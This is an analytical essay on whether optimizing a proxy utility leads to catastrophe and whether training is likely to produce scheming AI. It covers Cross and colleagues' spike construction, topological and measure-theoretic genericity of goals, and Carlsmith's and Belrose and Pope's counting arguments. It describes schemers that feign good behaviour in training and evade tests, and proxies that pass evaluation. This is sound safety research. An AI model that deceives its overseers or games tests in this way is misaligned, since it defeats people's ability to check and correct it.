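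Cross and colleagues prove that every f has a catastrophic proxy, however small α and β are. To build one, they choose a state b where f is 0 and another state a. They clip f to the range from λ to 1 − λ, where λ is a small number. Then they add a narrow upward spike at b that reaches 1 and a narrow downward spike at a that reaches 0. The resulting g has its only maximum at b, so an agent that optimizes hard enough for g will almost certainly end up very close to b, where f is almost 0. Outside the spikes, f and g differ by at most λ, which we can set to α/2 or less. Narrow enough spikes have a total probability below β, because the sampling distribution has a density.

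For example, let f(x) = |2x − 1| on the interval [0, 1], so the worst outcome is 1/2, and let α = 0.01 and β = 0.001. With uniform sampling, we can use λ = 0.005 and two spikes, each 0.0004 wide. Then f and g differ by at most 0.005 on 99.92% of outcomes.

The harm appears only when the agent optimizes hard. The Boltzmann optimizer, one of several that Cross and colleagues consider, multiplies each state's initial probability by e^(kg) and rescales, where k is the optimizing power. If all outcomes start equally likely, the upward spike in the example has a probability of about 1% at k = 1,000, 45% at k = 2,000 and 99% at k = 3,000. At k = 1,000, expected human utility is still about 0.99.

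In a finite world, a strict enough test excludes catastrophic proxies. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two switches, each with two positions. The setting that makes two trains crash has a human utility of 0. An agent could give the crash a utility of 1 and agree with humans about the other three settings, thus disagreeing on a quarter of the states. The test for finite worlds allows no tolerance α, so if β is less than 1/4, only f itself passes. With 20 such switches there are about a million settings, so β would have to be below about one in a million. In the continuous model no single state has positive probability, so no β is strict enough.

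The researchers could test b directly. If the sampling distribution gave b a probability of at least β, g(b) would have to be within α of 0, so b could not be the maximum. But a proxy could still peak right next to b. Cross and colleagues note that even if the researchers sample only b, some proxies lead to human utility below any given positive level.

### Existence and likelihood

Cross and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows only that catastrophic proxies exist, and that the one they construct is "not particularly natural". Their proof also implies that any function less than λ/2 from g in the sup norm stays within α of f outside the spikes and has its maximum inside the upward spike. The proxies that peak this close to b therefore include a whole ball around g. Any distribution that gives every sup-norm ball positive probability also gives these proxies positive probability,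 but that probability could be 10% or one in a trillion.

To estimate it, we would need a distribution over the utility functions that training produces. One candidate is a simplicity prior, which assigns higher probability to functions that shorter computer programs can generate. In *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, a blog post about the paper, Cross warns that the choice of programming language can make the probability of catastrophe arbitrarily large or small.

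The research group Dovetail, where Cross works, had earlier made a stronger conjecture. In its project description, *Formalizing the fragility of values*, it expected that a "non-trivial fraction" of the approximations AI systems would actually learn would be catastrophic, and that a non-trivial fraction would be good. The theorem doesn't support either claim, because a fraction requires a measure.

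### Peaking exactly at the worst outcome

Without a measure, we might still ask whether such functions are exceptional. Let b be a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, and let K be the set of continuous functions g on the interval from 0 to 1 with g(x) ≤ g(b) for every x. If b is the worst outcome for humans, every function in K makes it a best outcome for the agent. We no longer require a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1, because the definition of shy sets involves adding functions together. K includes functions that reach their maximum at other points too, such as the constant functions. If we required the maximum to occur only at b, K would no longer be closed in the sup norm, but it would be large or small in all the same senses.

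In the sup norm, K is nowhere dense because it is closed and contains no ball. It is closed because if a sequence of functions in K converges to g, the inequality g(x) ≤ g(b) holds in the limit. It contains no ball because every function in K can be moved out of K by a small change. For any g in K and any ε > 0, continuity gives a point c near b with g(c) > g(b) − ε/2. Adding a narrow bump that has height ε at c and is zero at b produces a function within ε of g. Its value at c exceeds its value at b by more than ε/2, so it is not in K. Every function within ε/4 of this new one also has a higher value at c than at b, so it is outside K too.

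**Prevalence.** In the same space, K is not shy. By the translate test, it is enough to show that K contains a shifted copy of every compact set C of continuous functions. Balka and colleagues prove that a single function h limits how fast all the functions in C vary. This h is continuous and strictly increasing, with h(0) = 0, and satisfies |u(x) − u(z)| < h(|x − z|) for every u in C and any two different points x and z. They define h(t) as t plus the largest difference between the values of any function in C at two points no more than t apart.

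Now let p(x) = −h(|x − b|), a sharp peak at b. For any u in C and any x other than b,

(u + p)(b) − (u + p)(x) = u(b) − u(x) + h(|x − b|) > 0.

So u + p has its only maximum at b, and adding p moves all of C into K. K therefore contains a shifted copy of every compact set, so it is neither shy nor Haar meager, even though it is meager. K isn't prevalent either, because prevalent sets are dense and K is nowhere dense.

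A set that is not shy can still have probability zero. The sets of functions that peak only at b, for different values of b, are disjoint, and the argument above shows that none of them is shy. There are uncountably many of these sets, but a probability distribution can give positive probability to at most countably many disjoint sets, so all but countably many of them have probability zero. Elekes and Nagy report a theorem of Sławomir Solecki which implies that every infinite-dimensional separable Banach space contains uncountably many disjoint closed sets that are not shy.

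A Brownian path peaks at a given b with probability zero, because right after b it almost certainly rises above its value there. If we shift the path by subtracting m|x − b|^0.4, the probability of a peak at b tends to 1 as m grows. So if K is not shy, we can conclude only that, whatever noise we add, some starting function gives a positive probability of landing in K.

**Smooth functions.** If we allow only functions with a continuous derivative, we can call two of them close when their values and slopes are both close everywhere. A smooth function that peaks at an interior point has slope zero there, so every function in K satisfies g′(b) = 0. The functions that satisfy this condition form a proper subspace, and Hunt and colleagues note that every proper subspace is shy. The multiples of x are a probe here, because adding sx to g raises the slope at b by s, so the slope is zero for only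 one value of s. The subspace is also nowhere dense, because it is closed and adding any nonzero multiple of x, however small, to a function in it gives a function outside it. Since K is contained in this subspace, K is both shy and nowhere dense among smooth functions.

Requiring smoothness reverses the verdict about prevalence, just as it reversed a verdict about ergodicity. The earlier argument used a peak sharp enough to overwhelm any function in C, which no smooth peak can do. For example, no smooth p makes both x + p(x) and −x + p(x) peak at b, because p would need a slope of −1 at b for the first and 1 for the second.

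The result also depends on b being an interior point. If the worst outcome is 0, such as having no money, the function −x peaks there. Every smooth function whose slopes are within 1/2 of −1 is strictly decreasing, so it also peaks at 0. The set of functions that peak at 0 therefore contains a ball, so it is neither shy nor meager. It is still nowhere dense among continuous functions in the sup norm, where a tiny bump near 0 can move the maximum.

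The researchers' test uses a different kind of closeness, which allows two functions to differ greatly on a set of small probability. If the sampling density is positive everywhere, this amounts to convergence in measure. K is now dense, because we can add a tall enough and narrow enough spike at b to any continuous function. Its complement is also dense, because we can put the spike somewhere else.

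Category can't settle the tie, because the whole space is meager in itself. Oxtoby's argument about the area distance applies here too, since a narrow spike can take a function outside any fixed bounds. Every subset is therefore both meager and comeager, so calling a set comeager doesn't distinguish it from any other.

Limiting utilities to the range from 0 to 1, as Cross and colleagues do, doesn't solve this problem. Each of their functions reaches 1, so it stays above 1/2 on some interval with rational endpoints. For each such interval, the functions that are at least 1/2 throughout it form a closed set, and a narrow downward spike inside the interval takes a function out of that set. There are countably many such intervals, so this space is also meager in itself.

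We could instead complete the space by including all measurable functions and treating functions as the same if they differ only on a null set. Baire's theorem would then apply, but K would no longer be well defined, because a single point is a null set and so functions in the completed space have no definite value at b.

### Peaking near the worst outcome

An agent whose utility peaks at 0.5001 is hardly safer than one whose utility peaks at 0.5. For f(x) = |2x − 1|, any outcome within 0.005 of 1/2 has a human utility of at most 0.01. A proof that K is nowhere dense therefore gives little reassurance. If g has its only maximum at b, a small change can take g out of K, but any sufficiently small change leaves the new maximum very close to b.

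For a distance r > 0, the functions whose maxima all lie within r of b include a tent that rises to 1 at b and falls to 0 at a distance of r. Every function in the open ball of radius 1/2 around this tent, in the sup norm, is above 1/2 at b and below 1/2 at distances of r or more, so its maxima also lie within r of b. In a ball of the same radius around a tent centred more than 2r from b, every function peaks more than r from b.

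The set of near-catastrophic functions and the set of their rivals therefore both contain sup-norm open sets. Neither set is meager, comeager, shy or prevalent, so we can't use category or prevalence to determine which one contains most utility functions. The same is true of smooth functions if we replace the tent with a smooth bump.

A probability distribution does give an answer, but it depends on which distribution is used. By Lévy's arcsine law, Brownian motion on the interval from 0 to 1 has about a 0.6% chance of peaking within 0.005 of 1/2 and about a 4.5% chance of peaking within 0.005 of 0. Under this distribution, near-catastrophe is therefore more likely if the worst outcome is at 0 than if it is at 1/2. Adding a tall enough tent-shaped function, centered on the worst outcome, to every path can bring either probability arbitrarily close to 100%.

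### Finite data and unbounded outcomes

Researchers can compare g with f at only finitely many outcomes. This suggests the topology of pointwise convergence, in which a neighbourhood of f consists of the functions that are within some ε of f at finitely many chosen points. Checking b and one better outcome shows that g is not in K, so the complement of K is open. K also contains no nonempty open set, because a function can always have a spike at an unchecked outcome, so K is nowhere dense. But the functions that peak within r of b are dense, and so are those that peak elsewhere, because any finite list of outcomes leaves room for a spike in both regions. This space is also meager in itself, for the same reason as under convergence in measure.

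| What has to be close | Functions that peak at b | Functions that peak only within r of b |
|---|---|---|
| Values everywhere (sup norm) | Nowhere dense, but not shy | Contain a ball, as does their complement |
| Values and slopes everywhere | Nowhere dense and shy | Contain a ball, as does their complement |
| Values on most outcomes (convergence in measure) | Dense, as is their complement | Dense, as is their complement |
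| Values at finitely many outcomes (pointwise convergence) | Nowhere dense | Dense, as is their complement |

When outcomes have no upper limit, as with amounts of money, there are more topologies to choose from. In the weak Whitney topology for continuous functions on the whole line, two functions are close if they nearly agree on a large bounded interval, however much they differ outside it. The strong Whitney topology, whose use in voting theory Greinecker criticizes, requires them to be close everywhere, and the permitted difference may shrink towards zero as outcomes grow. Both topologies have versions that also compare derivatives.

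K is nowhere dense in both Whitney topologies, but having a best outcome is topologically exceptional only in the weak one. In the weak topology, the functions that exceed a given number M somewhere form an open dense set, since we can add a tall bump far away. A topologically generic utility function is therefore unbounded above and has no maximum. In the strong topology, every function that stays within 1/3 of the tent has a maximum, and it lies within r of b.

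### What could justify a topology

One reason to prefer a topology is that it matches what training and testing can detect. Random testing favours the topology of convergence in measure. In the earlier example, a test of 1,000 random outcomes would have about a 45% chance of missing both spikes. A test of 10,000 would almost certainly find at least one, but if the spikes were a hundred times narrower, it would miss both 92% of the time. A utility function can be close to f in this topology and still lead to a catastrophe.

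Another reason is that changing the utility function slightly, in the sense of the topology, should only slightly change what the agent achieves. The sup norm meets this standard, because optimizing for a g that is within ε of f everywhere lowers human utility by at most 2ε compared with optimizing for f, much as with proxy rewards in a finite decision process. In *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, Cross accepts that a sup-norm test would exclude the worst proxies but doubts that anyone could carry it out, because a change in one small region can greatly alter the largest difference between f and g.

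These two reasons support different topologies, which is why the theorem is worrying. But neither is a reason to expect utility functions to be topologically generic. The sup norm is useful because it limits the harm from small errors, and that has no bearing on which errors training makes.

The sup norm is also stricter than necessary. Suppose g never exceeds f by more than ε, and is at least f − ε at one of the best outcomes for humans. Then the loss is at most 2ε, even if g is far too low everywhere else. Underestimates of bad outcomes do no harm, and the downward spike in Cross and colleagues' proof only gives g a minimum of 0. Researchers would still need to rule out large overestimates at every outcome.

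The difference between the two topologies can disappear if g cannot vary too quickly. Suppose the slopes of f and g are never steeper than 10, and g passes the uniform test with α = 0.01 and β = 0.001. Every interval of length 0.001 then contains a point where f and g differ by at most 0.01. Within such an interval, their difference changes by at most 20 × 0.001 = 0.02, so they differ by at most 0.03 anywhere. Optimizing for g instead of f therefore lowers f by at most 0.06. The spike in the example, by contrast, has a slope of about 5,000.

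More generally, within any compact set of functions, convergence in measure implies convergence in the sup norm. The functions that a fixed-size neural network with bounded parameters can represent typically form such a set. A strict enough random test would then exclude catastrophic proxies, so the theorem depends on allowing arbitrary continuous functions.

But "strict enough" may be far beyond what anyone could achieve. If three numbers describe each state, the intervals become cubes of volume 0.001, with sides of 0.1. When the slope in each direction is at most 10, moving one number by 0.1 can change the difference between f and g by 2, more than the whole range of utilities, so the test provides no guarantee. Cross and colleagues have in mind worlds described by the positions of all their atoms, which would take vastly more than three numbers.

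Which topology matters for behaviour also depends on how the agent chooses. Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the top share q of the options. In the example, if a quantilizer picks from the top 1% of outcomes according to g, at most 4% of its choices can land in the upward spike, which is 0.0004 wide. In general, if sampling is uniform, its expected human utility is at most 2(α + β/q) below that of a quantilizer that uses f. For a fixed q, this bound tends to zero as the test becomes stricter, so convergence in measure is enough to make a quantilizer's performance close to that of one with human values. The drawback is that even a quantilizer that uses f doesn't always choose the best outcome.

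Researchers could also look for guarantees that don't involve distance. In another of Cross and colleagues' models, human utility increases with each of several attributes of the world, and training ensures that the agent's utility does too, though the agent may trade the attributes off differently. Suppose a restaurant can achieve any customer satisfaction s and number of meals m, in suitable units, with s² + m² ≤ 1, and human utility is 2s + m. An agent that values both attributes will choose a point on the curve s² + m² = 1, because anywhere else it could increase one attribute without reducing the other. Human utility on this curve ranges from 1, with many meals and no satisfaction, to about 2.24. By their theorem, some agent of this kind would choose the worst point on the curve, but none would choose s = m = 0, where human utility is 0.

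## 2023 to 2026: what arguments from "most possible goals" need

The spike construction shows that a dangerous utility function can pass a test, but not that training is likely to produce one. Carlsmith (2023) asks in *Scheming AIs* how likely training is to produce a schemer, a model that behaves well in training to help itself or other AI systems gain power later.

### Carlsmith's counting argument

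Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during each training episode. Carlsmith describes several kinds of model that would score well. One values those coins, another values something that nearly always comes with them, and a third values the reward itself. Each of these must have a fairly specific goal, whereas a schemer could have almost any goal that extends beyond the episode, as long as scoring well now would help it pursue that goal later. In this sense there are "more" high-scoring schemers than other high-scoring models, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

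Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and is hesitant about it, because it assumes training is equally likely to select each of the models we count. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and we know only that Bob ate at one of them, counting restaurants gives a 91% chance that he ate Chinese food. But if Bob chooses a cuisine first and we don't know which he prefers, 50% is more reasonable. Training might likewise favour one kind of model over another, however many goals each kind allows.

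Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the counting argument. It holds that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is good reason to think training avoids it. Carlsmith's gut estimate, which doesn't come from a count, is a probability of scheming of about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its situation, is somewhat better than human-level, and was trained by standard methods on long, varied, real-world tasks.

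Carlsmith also notes that the space of possible goals seems infinite, so "more" has to refer to a measure. On a real computer, though, a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, have only finitely many possible settings, which we could in principle count.

### Belrose and Pope's objection

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, show that the same reasoning can lead to a false conclusion. They consider a network that learned to add two numbers below 10,000 from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. A function that fits the examples can give any of these sums for each of the other pairs, so there are about 10^430,096,561 such functions, and only one of them is addition. A function picked uniformly at random from these would get about 5,000 of the roughly 100 million remaining problems right. But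 real networks do learn to add, so training is very different from picking uniformly from the functions that fit.

Some networks fit the training data and fail elsewhere. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who found such networks by rewarding them for doing badly on data outside the training set. These networks got less than 53% of new cases right, compared with 50% for guessing and 98.5% for ordinary training. Many of them had weights close to those of the normally trained network. Being close to a bad network is therefore weak evidence of how likely training is to produce one.

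Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome unless we have a reason to favour some over others. The principle gives different answers depending on how we divide up the outcomes. If we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a 50% chance. They apply the same criticism to the hazy version, since there are also many ways for a network to fit its training data and fail elsewhere. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

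The addition example refutes the strict argument, at least if that argument counts functions, but it is less effective against the hazy one. Before anyone had tested large networks, it was reasonable to take the risk of such failures seriously, and the evidence that removed the worry was about those failures, not scheming. Rejecting the principle of indifference also removes a reason to think scheming is likely, but it doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. To show that, Belrose and Pope need evidence that training disfavours schemers. They briefly offer some, such as the tendency of networks to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could get away with scheming.

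Belrose and Pope also consider a defence of the counting argument. The philosopher Michael Huemer allows us to assign equal probabilities by indifference only over variables that explain the others, so if a model's goal explains its behaviour, we might do this for goals but not for behaviours. Belrose and Pope answer that networks probably have no separate component that holds a goal, and that talk of goals summarizes behaviour. If they are right, a probability distribution over goals has to come from a distribution over whatever produces the behaviour.

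### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger and others replied in the comments that the count should be over programs, or over settings of a network's weights, and that simple functions have more of these. One commenter added that uniform sampling from function space may not make sense. This is correct for continuous functions, because no useful measure on them is unchanged by shifts. The addition example avoids this problem only because it has finitely many inputs and outputs.

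Counting programs reverses the conclusion about addition. Suppose we generate a very long program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. If the first k bits are enough to specify a function, the rest can be anything, so the function has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ. Say a program for addition takes 1,000 bits. A program that stores its answers in a table needs about 14.3 bits per answer. It can store anything for the untested pairs, but it must match all 992 examples, which has a probability of about 1/2¹⁴¹⁷³. Addition is therefore more than 2¹³⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as all the tables that fit the data combined.

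A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay applies the same idea to goals. A program that leaves its goal open is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness, and the random bits that follow fill in the goal. Suppose the goal the developers intended takes h bits to specify, and the planning and deception that scheming requires take s bits. If everything else is equal, schemers are 2ʰ⁻ˢ times as likely as models with the intended goal. With h = 200 and s = 150, the odds are about a quadrillion to one in favour of scheming, and swapping the two numbers reverses the odds.

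The commenter argues that s should be small for a powerful AI system, because such a system must already be able to plan and deceive. But program length ignores running time, and a schemer has to keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling. Nobody has measured h or s for a neural network, and the weights of a network are not random bits of a program. The reply shows that a counting argument need not imply that networks fail to generalize, but it doesn't settle whether the right count favours schemers.

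### Comeager and prevalent sets of scheming goals

Baire category and prevalence can't replace the missing probability measure over goals. Even if the goals that favour scheming were comeager or prevalent among continuous utility functions, training could still have probability zero of producing one. An orbit majority would have the same limitation unless training made the permutations of a goal about equally likely.

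Scheming goals are also unlikely to be generic in either sense. Suppose the possible outcomes form an interval, and scale each utility function so that its worst outcome has utility 0 and its best has utility 1. An honest model gets a random outcome from a distribution whose density is positive everywhere. A schemer gets its best outcome if it succeeds and its worst if it fails.

If success is certain, scheming is better for every utility function except the constant ones, for which scheming and honesty are equally good. The constant functions are nowhere dense and shy, so a preference for scheming is generic in both senses. But if scheming succeeds only 90% of the time, it is better exactly when the honest model's expected utility is below 0.9. Honesty is then better for a function that equals 1 except for a narrow dip, and scheming is better for one that equals 0 except for a narrow peak.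 In both cases, the same option remains better for every function close enough in the sup norm. The set of functions for which honesty is better and the set for which scheming is better therefore each contain a ball, so neither is meager, comeager, shy or prevalent. This is true even if the chance of failure is one in a billion, since we can make the dip narrower.

### Why network goals are a meager and shy set

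Even a claim that holds for generic continuous goals may not apply to AI systems built from neural networks. Suppose a network takes an outcome, described by finitely many numbers, and returns its utility. Suppose also that the possible outcomes form an infinite, closed and bounded set. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants (which count as weights here), and applies a fixed continuous activation function to the results, though the last layer usually omits this function.

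The proof that such goals are negligible starts with a result in Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, that the map from weights to functions is continuous in the sup norm. If the weights and outcomes stay within fixed bounds, so do all the numbers inside the network. On a bounded range, a small enough change in the activation function's input changes its output by as little as we like, wherever in the range the input lies. Applying this to each layer in turn shows that a small change in the weights changes the utility of every outcome only slightly.

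For each whole number C, the settings with every weight between −C and C form a closed, bounded and therefore compact set in Rⁿ. The map from weights to utility functions is continuous, so the corresponding utility functions also form a compact set, K_C. Every setting's weights lie within some bound, so K₁, K₂, K₃ and so on together contain every goal the network can have. Each K_C is nowhere dense and shy in the infinite-dimensional space of continuous functions. Their union is therefore meager, and it is also shy because Hunt and colleagues showed that any countable union of shy sets is shy.

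For a given activation function, the goals of networks of all sizes together are still meager and shy, because there are only countably many ways to choose the number of layers and the size of each. But for the usual activation functions these goals are also dense, like the rationals on the real line, because large enough networks can approximate any continuous function.

On an actual computer, a network's weights have only finitely many settings, so any rule that assigns one continuous utility function to each setting gives finitely many goals. A finite set of functions is nowhere dense and shy, so the conclusion holds even if the network doesn't output a utility.

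A claim can therefore hold for a topologically generic continuous goal, and for almost every continuous goal, but fail for every goal a network can have. For example, a typical continuous function, in both senses of "typical", has no derivative at any point. This implies that there is no number M such that moving the outcome by a distance t always changes its utility by at most Mt. Such an M does exist for every goal of a network that uses common activation functions, because these have bounded slopes, and Petersen and colleagues show that the network's function then has a bounded slope too.

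### From weights to goals

A network's weights are a point in Rⁿ, so they can have a probability distribution with a density, as random starting weights usually do. The probability of a set of goals is then the total probability of the weights that produce a goal in that set.

The result can look very different from a distribution we would have chosen over goals directly. Consider a tiny network with the utility function

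f(x) = a max(0, wx + b),

where x is between 0 and 1 and the three weights a, w and b are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. If b and w + b are both negative, wx + b is negative for every x, so f is zero everywhere. This happens for 37.5% of the weights. Constant functions are nowhere dense and shy among continuous functions, but here the network is indifferent between all outcomes more than a third of the time. If we replace max(0, wx + b) with tanh(wx + b), where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function, f is constant only if a or w is zero, and the probability drops to zero.

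Weights that are far apart can also produce nearly the same goal. Petersen and colleagues construct sequences of networks whose functions tend to zero everywhere while their steepest slopes, and therefore their weights, grow without limit. So a search near one setting of the weights can miss other settings that produce almost the same goal.

Training then changes the distribution. Nikolaou and colleagues' result on gradient descent implies, for the networks it covers, that a null set of weights still has probability zero after finitely many steps, but it doesn't limit how much the probability of other sets can change. Carlsmith imagines that there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for each goal that isn't schemer-like. If each step of training can at least halve the number of remaining goals, 100 steps of selection against schemers would cancel this ratio, and a large training run may have more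 than a million steps.

This calculation works only if those 100 steps distinguish schemers from other models. If both earn exactly the same reward, rewarding good behaviour a million times leaves the odds unchanged. Carlsmith points out that scheming takes extra reasoning, which may reduce performance, and considers it important whether training penalizes that reduction. If it doesn't, the outcome depends on inductive biases, the features of training that favour one solution over another for reasons other than the data.

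Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, describes one such bias. For a Bayesian learner with n examples, the total probability of the weights around a solution is roughly proportional to e^−(nL + λ log n). L is the solution's average error, and λ is smaller if more of the surrounding weights do almost equally well. Suppose the intended solution has L = 0 and λ = 1,000, while a shortcut has L = 0.001 and λ = 100. With a million examples, the exponent is about −13,800 for the intended solution and −2,400 for the shortcut, so the shortcut is more probable. With 100 million examples, the exponents are about −18,400 and −101,800, so the intended solution is more probable.

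*You Are What You Eat* (2025) uses this theory to argue that training could find, and perhaps stay at, an undesirable interpretation of the data, even if perfectly aligned behaviour is the unique best fit. More data of the same kind can correct a shortcut that makes errors but not a schemer that makes none, because L is then zero for both solutions and only λ matters. The formula describes Bayesian learning, which gradient descent may only approximate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise holds that inductive biases determine which goal a model learns among those consistent with its training. It rates the chance of undesirable long-term goals arising this way as anywhere from "very unlikely to plausible", depending on those biases and on how people use the system.

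### Bertrand's paradox

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a blog post, compares the choice of a measure over goals to Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. The answer depends on how we draw the chord. If the circle has radius 1, the chord is longer than a side exactly when its midpoint is less than 1/2 from the centre.

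| How to draw the chord | Chance that its midpoint is within d of the centre | Chance that it is longer than a side |
|---|---|---|
| Join two random points on the circle | (2/π) arcsin d | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point on a random radius as the midpoint | d | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point in the disc as the midpoint | d² | 1/4 |

All three methods are uniform in some sense, and the post concludes that "random" has no meaning here until we know how the chord is drawn. The three distributions agree on which sets of chords are null. Under each of them, for example, a chord passes exactly through the centre with probability zero. But they assign different probabilities to sets of positive measure, and a claim that most goals are dangerous is about a set of that kind.

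A commenter on the post replied that almost any sample space makes friendly goals rare, unless we build a lot of specific information into it. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay made a similar claim about all measures that seem reasonable. These replies have some merit, because different measures can give different probabilities that all fall below the same bound. All three answers to Bertrand's puzzle, for example, are at most 1/2. If friendly goals take many bits to describe, a distribution that spreads its probability over a huge number of goals without favouring friendly ones will make friendly goals rare.

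But "almost any" measure raises the original problem again, because we would need a way to compare the sizes of sets of measures. The post's author calls the reply a counting argument about counting arguments. The exception for specific information also matters. Training on human text and human feedback adds a lot of it, so the distribution of trained models may well be one of the exceptions. The commenter largely accepts this. Using numbers invented for illustration, the commenter puts the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹. The commenter raises this to perhaps 20% after training on text and perhaps 50% after further training, so almost all of the final estimate comes from beliefs about training.

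The post gives an example from biology. Probably only a tiny fraction of the possible DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would also give it legs, yet evolution produced many intelligent animals with legs. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares counting arguments to creationist arguments that proteins are too improbable to have evolved. The protein that detects green light is about 96% similar to the one that detects red, so evolution didn't have to find it from scratch. AI developers also start from existing systems and human data, so Gyges thinks the size of the space of possible minds tells us little about the minds they will build.

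These comparisons work well against claims about random minds, but less well against Carlsmith's argument, which counts only models that already do well in training. Natural selection could favour legs because legs affected survival, but training can favour friendly goals over scheming ones only if the difference affects reward or if inductive biases happen to help.

Some evidence suggests that such biases can help. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points to the CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin. Placing the coin randomly in a couple of percent of training levels fixed the problem, although countless stranger rules would also have fitted those levels. But that agent wasn't capable of scheming, and its mistake was visible as soon as researchers moved the coin.

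In principle, researchers could estimate the relevant measure directly by training many models from different random starting weights and counting the schemers. To count them, they would need a way to recognize a schemer that behaves well whenever it expects a test.
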